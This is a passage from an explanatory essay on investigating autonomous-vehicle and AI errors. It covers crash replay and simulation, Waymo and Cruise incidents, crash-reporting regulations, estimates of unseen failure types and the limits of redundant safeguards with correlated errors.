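In open-loop replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the software in its original order and compare the new output with the old. The software's commands don't change the recording. Because the inputs are real, the method suits questions about detection, such as whether a new version would classify the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. It becomes unreliable once the software would have acted differently. For example, once Uber's later version began to brake, data recorded at 45 mph would no longer match what a braking car's sensors would have picked up.

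Closed-loop replay deals with this by using a simulator, which places the car and the other road users where they were at a chosen moment and generates the matching sensor readings. The software responds to the readings with a command. The simulator then calculates where the command takes the car, moves the other road users, generates the next readings, and repeats the cycle.

In a simulation, the other road users may follow fixed paths, as the second vehicle does in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), or they may react according to a model of human behaviour. A simulated driver on a fixed path may run into the back of a car that any real driver would have avoided. If the other road users react, the result depends on whether the model is right.

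Engineers also have to choose when the replay starts. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes a method that goes back only by the car's minimum reaction time, because an earlier start could change everything that follows. If a modified planner then avoids the collision, the failure was avoidable and worth studying.

Engineers can test a driving model by changing the scene instead of the software. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) adds a stationary car, a standing pedestrian or a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 metres a second to driving scenes, and compares each model's planned path with and without the addition. The benchmark uses 12,540 edited predictions per model. Researchers could not have a human driver repeat the same road that many times with one pedestrian added.

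### Putting software into fatal crashes

Waymo used closed-loop simulation to put its software in the place of drivers in real fatal crashes (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*). The study started with 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, which an outside engineering firm reconstructed without knowing what the work was for. Seventy-two crashes were suitable, with 91 drivers to replace. Of these, 52 were initiators, whose unexpected action led to the collision, and 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else.

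A simulated car that obeyed the speed limit would reach a junction later than the speeding driver it replaced, and might avoid the collision by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted, and started the simulation well before the other vehicle came within sensor range. They assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, which generally makes the test harder.

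The software avoided all 52 collisions as initiator. As responder it avoided 82 per cent (32 of 39) and made another four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, as it had hit the original one.

The result for initiators is not very surprising, since software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will rarely start the kind of crash that speeding or running a light causes. Because all the crashes came from human driving, the study could show whether the software repeats people's errors but was unlikely to reveal errors that only software makes. For example, Chandler's fatal crashes would not have led anyone to test a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

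Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, report a single outcome for each simulation and did not model how much the results might vary. Waymo had already acknowledged more generally, in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), that such simulations predict what could have happened but cannot establish exactly what would have happened, because people behave unpredictably just before a crash.

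### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo now makes similar comparisons for individual collisions. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between that vehicle and the large Chevrolet in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

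Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked as soon as the girl began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The model, called NIEON, represents a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that the model considers what a driver does after the child becomes visible but ignores the caution the driver owed before that. He argues that a child running out from between vehicles at school drop-off time is an ordinary event that a careful driver would have allowed for. The model is given the same speed as the automated car, so the comparison cannot show whether 17 mph was too fast.

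Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9²). If the car had been travelling at just under 16 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

Waymo's claim about reaction time may well be correct, since computers react faster than people. But the choice of starting point largely determined the result, and a method that restarts one reaction time before a failure has the same weakness. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, and as of March the NTSB had not determined a cause.

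### Simulators that leave out the crash

A closed-loop replay is useful only if the simulator produces a collision when one would really happen. In some newer simulators, called world models, a network trained on driving videos generates the next few seconds of camera images from the current view and the car's planned path. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports a test of two of them, Vista and GEM, on 100 scenes from dashcam footage of real collisions. When started half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9 scenes and GEM in 12. In the others, the car slowed although its planned path did not call for it, the vehicle ahead matched its speed, or the other road user changed course or vanished.

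The study attributes this to the training videos, which almost always end safely because the people who record them avoid most crashes. When the researchers trained a network on both routine driving and accident videos, it generated the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also generated a false collision in 4 of 50 ordinary clips from the accident collection. The test scenes came from that collection too, though not from the training videos, so the network may succeed less often elsewhere.

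An engineer who tested a dangerous manoeuvre in Vista would usually see it end well. More traditional simulators have a similar problem if their developers did not think to include the feature that caused the original error, such as glare or a worn road marking. Waymo checks some of its simulator's assumptions by driving on closed courses, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). These checks can correct a wrong assumption but may not reveal that a feature is missing.

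### Do the errors repeat?

Replay is most useful if a machine makes the same error whenever it is given the same input. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with six vision-language models in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*. Each picture showed a spiral line with eight coloured dots, and the model had to list the colours in order from the start of the line. Ten people did the same task and were right at least 98.6 per cent of the time, however tightly the line was wound. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent on loose spirals to 20.3 per cent on tight ones.

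Hong and colleagues ran every model three times on the same 300 pictures. Agreement between a model's runs on which pictures it got right, measured by κ, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Part of that agreement comes from the set's mix of easy and hard spirals, since any model that usually gets the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong will appear consistent.

The wrong answers are stronger evidence. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7 per cent of cases for Kimi K3 and 74.3 per cent for GLM-4.6V, and the other four models fell in between. Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so random guesses would almost never match.

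Many of the errors also had a recognisable form, in which the model followed the line correctly for a while, then jumped outwards to a dot on the neighbouring turn and continued from there. GPT-5.4 did this on about 3% of loose spirals and 53% of tight ones. These results are close to what an error catalogue needs, since they give the form of an error, a condition that provokes it and a rate. But Gemini 3 Flash did this on only about 3% of tight spirals, and most of its errors there took other forms.

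### Why a second run can differ

The same experiment shows that replay is not exact. When two runs both failed, their wrong answers differed in 26 to 58 per cent of cases. One cause is the randomness built into many language models, which engineers can control if they have the random seed.

Arithmetic is a less obvious cause. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs or between types of chip. The difference rarely matters, but it can reverse the order of two classes with almost equal scores.

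Timing matters more in a car, where several programs run at once. If a camera image arrives a few milliseconds late, the software may not use it until the next cycle. The false braking that led to Tesla's recall in October 2021 depended on how regularly two chips ran, so engineers who replayed the images on an ordinary computer might never have reproduced it.

Small differences can then grow. At 45 mph, a car that brakes a tenth of a second later is two metres further along the road. Its cameras capture the pedestrian from a slightly different angle, which may change how the software classifies her. In software like Uber's, that change would have erased her tracking history.

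Engineers therefore need to replay an event many times and report how often the error returns. If it appears in 30 per cent of replays, a single replay has a 70 per cent chance of missing it, but the chance that ten independent replays all miss it is under 3 per cent.

### What the rules require

Regulators do not generally require the recordings that replay needs. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision. It requires the car to store an entry, with the time and the reason where appropriate, whenever certain events occur, including the system switching on or off, signalling the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. The record must also identify the software version. The record helps a court decide whether the person or the system was driving, but it contains none of the camera images or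 classifications that an engineer would need to find out why the car made an error.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The criteria include a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment.

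The 30-second rule covers crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. In Tempe, the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off Uber's software. If companies had to report only crashes in which the system was on at impact, Uber could have left that one out.

The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the day it happened and filed the required report five days later, on 28 January.

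American agencies also need approval from the White House budget office to collect such information. In 2026 NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* sought to extend the approval for the reporting form, with modifications. A later notice with the same title asked for reinstatement for three years, which implies that the earlier approval had lapsed. The public had until 25 June to comment.

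The form is the company's summary of a crash, so an outside engineer cannot replay the crash from it. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep some fields confidential, including the description of what happened and the software version. Tesla had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes withheld in 2025.

### Who holds the recordings

Cruise had detailed recordings of the San Francisco crash, but did not mention in its first report to NHTSA that the car had dragged the woman. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

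The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to get recordings from a company. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. The car had sent its crash data to Tesla, but the company later told the family's lawyers that it could not find the data. The lawyers hired a specialist, who recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. In August 2025 a jury found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

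In Santa Monica the NTSB had video from a school's surveillance camera as well as from the car, so it did not have to rely on Waymo alone. The public has less evidence. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to share the video.

### What a log leaves unexplained

Even investigators with full access may not learn everything they need. Uber's log shows that 0.2 seconds before impact the software planned to slow the car, but because of a communication delay the NTSB could not tell whether the car began slowing before the operator took over. The log also records every change in how the software classified the woman, but not why the network classified her as a vehicle.

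Researchers can sometimes also examine a network's internal processing. Hong and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model with public weights, and tested what they could predict from its processing of a single dot on a line. They could always identify the dot's colour. At the best stage of the model's image processing, they could identify the next dot on the line 57.0 per cent of the time when the line was alone, and 36.6 per cent when two other lines ran nearby. Information about the line's path had therefore weakened before it reached the part of the model that produces words, which suggests that better instructions would not fully solve the problem. In a separate test, written instructions for tracing the line brought little improvement.

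The researchers could not do this with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the companies do not release those models' internal numbers. For these models they had only the answers and sometimes the reasoning text, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. An outside investigator of a robotaxi crash is usually in the same position, unless the manufacturer lets them run the software.

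## How complete can a catalogue be, and what protects against the errors it misses?

Logs and replay help engineers understand an error only after it has happened, so a catalogue built from them leaves out errors that no machine has made yet. Fixing known errors can make a system much safer if most future failures will repeat them, but if most will be new, engineers need protections that don't depend on the catalogue.

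### The heavy tail

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates both possibilities with hypothetical numbers. In the example, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Its developer drives a billion test miles, meets about 1,000 surprises and fixes the cause of each.

If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles, the car still meets a surprise every million miles, but nearly all of the 1,000 surprises in testing are of different kinds. After the fixes, about 99,000 kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises has risen only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

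Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events together make up a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that such a distribution could make it impossible to get autonomous vehicles acceptably safe simply by driving them and fixing the failures that occur.

Ordinary things can combine into rare situations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should go once the pedestrian has crossed, but wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow". Any training set will include people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include every arrangement of them. Fifty ordinary features of a street form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

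Koopman calculates what a heavy tail would do but does not show that driving has one, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. He also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but one fix can remove many. Software that keeps a pedestrian's history whenever it reclassifies her is safer in thousands of situations that nobody has listed. Some fixes, however, do not remove even the kind of surprise they were meant for.

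### Estimating what is missing

Engineers can use their failure records to estimate how heavy the tail is. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing rule is:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures

If a developer has recorded 200 failures, and 30 of them belong to types seen only once, about 15 per cent of the next failures will be of a new type. This estimate comes from treating each record in turn as if it were the next failure. For 30 of the 200, the other 199 include no failure of the same type.

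The rule would distinguish Koopman's two cases. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once in 1,000 records, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear once, and the estimate would be 99 per cent. The estimate also implies a limit on what fixes can achieve. If it is 15 per cent, perfectly fixing every recorded type would reduce failures by about 85 per cent, and the remaining failures would all be of types not yet recorded.

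The estimate is rough with only 200 records. If another 20 types had appeared exactly twice, its 95 per cent range would run from about 7 to 23 per cent. The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures, because broad entries leave fewer types that appear only once. It does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

The rule assumes that failures are independent and come from a mix that does not change. Failures in a fleet are often not independent. Waymo's 13 entries into construction zones in spring 2026 happened on three days, so an analyst could reasonably count them as 13 failures or as three. Catalogues compiled from news reports also over-represent strange cases, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

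Software updates break the second assumption. In the earlier invented example, half of the updated model's errors were missing from the old catalogue. No calculation on the old version's records could have predicted that share. A developer can start a new count with each release, but will then have fewer records to work from.

### How far a fleet has to drive

A developer could instead measure how often the cars cause harm, whatever the type of error. If the probability of harm is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without harm is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n miles without harm, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

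In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule gives 275 million miles without a death. Koopman's advice to test for three to ten times the expected distance between serious accidents uses the same multiple as its minimum.

Waymo had driven almost that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. A fair comparison with human drivers includes these crashes, because the human death rate also includes crashes that someone else caused.

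The Dallas crash happened in August, after the mileage count ended. If the other two were the only fatal crashes by June, Waymo's rate was about 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the 95 per cent upper bound was about 2.3, roughly twice the human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

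The evidence on less severe harm is much stronger because there are more events to count. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance on comparable roads. Waymo made that comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million earlier miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, other companies do not have to disclose comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for them.

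A good overall safety record can hide a serious weakness. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would accept those cars as safe.

The total also combines many software releases. Clubic reports that Waymo's cars added 50 million miles in the latest quarter. At that pace, a release in use for eleven weeks would cover about 42 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be about 7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, describes a similar difficulty with airliners. Most large types have had few accidents on record,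 but regulators certifying a new type have to judge whether it will be one of those.

### Starting from the harm

Systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works backwards from harm. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then ask when each command that controls the system would create a hazard. A hazard can arise if the controller fails to give a command, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time.

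One hazard for Cruise's robotaxi would be moving while a person is underneath it. The command to pull over after a collision creates this hazard if the software gives it before anyone has located the person. The analysts could therefore require the car to stay still after any contact until remote staff have checked the camera images. The requirement covers both errors that led Cruise's software to pull over, whether or not the analysts foresaw them. However, stationary cars block traffic, and the requirement works only if the car detects the contact.

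In another example from Khlaaf, an automated car must be able to move into the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². Engineers can check every lane change against that limit, whatever caused the software to misjudge the gap.

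Khlaaf also recommends defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. Narrowing those conditions leaves fewer situations to analyse. A general-purpose language model has no such limits, and Khlaaf argues that this makes its risks intractable to evaluate. For a car, the limits protect people only if somebody notices when the car is outside them. In Atlanta, the streets flooded before the warning that would have kept Waymo's cars away was issued.

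UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. The developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and a reviewer can look for weak steps. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that such an argument might cover unknown situations if the developer monitors unusual events aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar situation causes harm. The developer would also have to allow for many such situations arising together, as they did when the power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city.

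Hazard lists can be incomplete too. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that safety standards concentrate on already identified hazards, and that this is inadequate on open roads. Still, a car can injure people in far fewer ways than its software can go wrong, so a list of hazards is likely to be closer to complete than a list of errors.

### A second safeguard with different errors

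A second safeguard can also catch some of what the first one misses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory where a person misses 20 per cent of the hazards and an AI assistant misses 40 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent. An assistant too unreliable to work alone would then cut the missed hazards by more than half.

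If the errors are correlated, the benefit shrinks. For two safeguards that miss hazards with probabilities p and q, and whose errors have a correlation r:

probability that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If the person's and the assistant's misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.196, or about 14 per cent, of hazards, so the assistant's benefit falls from 12 percentage points to 6. At a correlation of about 0.61, the assistant misses every hazard that the person misses, so it provides no benefit.

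Radpour's figures are projections, and they assume that the person acts on every correct warning. He acknowledges that the greatest danger is people accepting wrong AI outputs uncritically, because they then repeat the machine's errors. He treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, which is too optimistic, because drivers who had experienced phantom braking sometimes turned the system off.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Individual versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were apparently harder for all the programmers, so having separate programmers did not make the errors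 independent.

Language models also tend to make the same errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the three wrong ones at random, they would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Checking one leading model with another can therefore miss errors they share, as can pairing image networks trained on similar pictures.

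A safeguard that works on a different principle is more promising. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai argues that cameras are not enough and that a driverless car needs several kinds of sensor. Waymo has an interest in defending its more expensive design, but the argument is sound, since a lidar would detect no object where a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. But extra sensors help mainly with detection. The car in San Antonio detected the floodwater and drove on, so it needed a second check on its decision.

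Koopman recommends such a check. Learned software drives the car, while a small conventional program compares its commands with simple limits and takes over if the car is about to exceed them. Engineers can test the small program far more thoroughly than the learned one. But it still needs the locations of obstacles, and if it gets them from the learned software, it will share that software's errors. In his 2018 talk, Koopman left open how to validate that part.

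Robotaxi companies also use people as a different kind of safeguard. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without remote assistants, and that the arrangement works only under certain conditions. The car must detect when it needs help and request it, which is difficult because learned software is overconfident. The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the request, and have enough time and control to resolve it. The company must also keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car usually cannot correct them. Cruise's staff lacked the time, and the agent who answered Waymo's question about a school bus in Austin made a mistake.

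### Are better models and ordinary engineering enough?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are more optimistic about ordinary methods. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they define a mistake as harm that an AI system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, because no adversary is trying to defeat it.

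The main measures proposed against errors a catalogue misses are making the systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, using shields that verify whether an action is safe, and releasing systems in stages. None of these requires a full catalogue of errors. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is some evidence that capable software and careful engineering can work together even when unlisted errors remain.

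The paper's argument concerns only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly. The paper notes that human mistakes rarely cause such harm, partly because the threshold is so high. The argument therefore does not imply that ordinary engineering will soon stop robotaxis from passing school buses.

Waymo's November update did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The remote agent's mistake accounts for at least one of the violations after the update.

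Koopman cites a report that a school district tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that when developers train a single model to do the whole driving task, it is hard to find training examples that remove a bad habit. If he is right, models that drive better may also be harder to repair.

These failures weaken the case for relying on testing and retraining, but not the case for keeping a system out of situations it handles badly. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating in the morning and afternoon while children were using school buses, and Waymo refused. The restriction would have protected the children at those times even if no one knew why the cars failed to stop.
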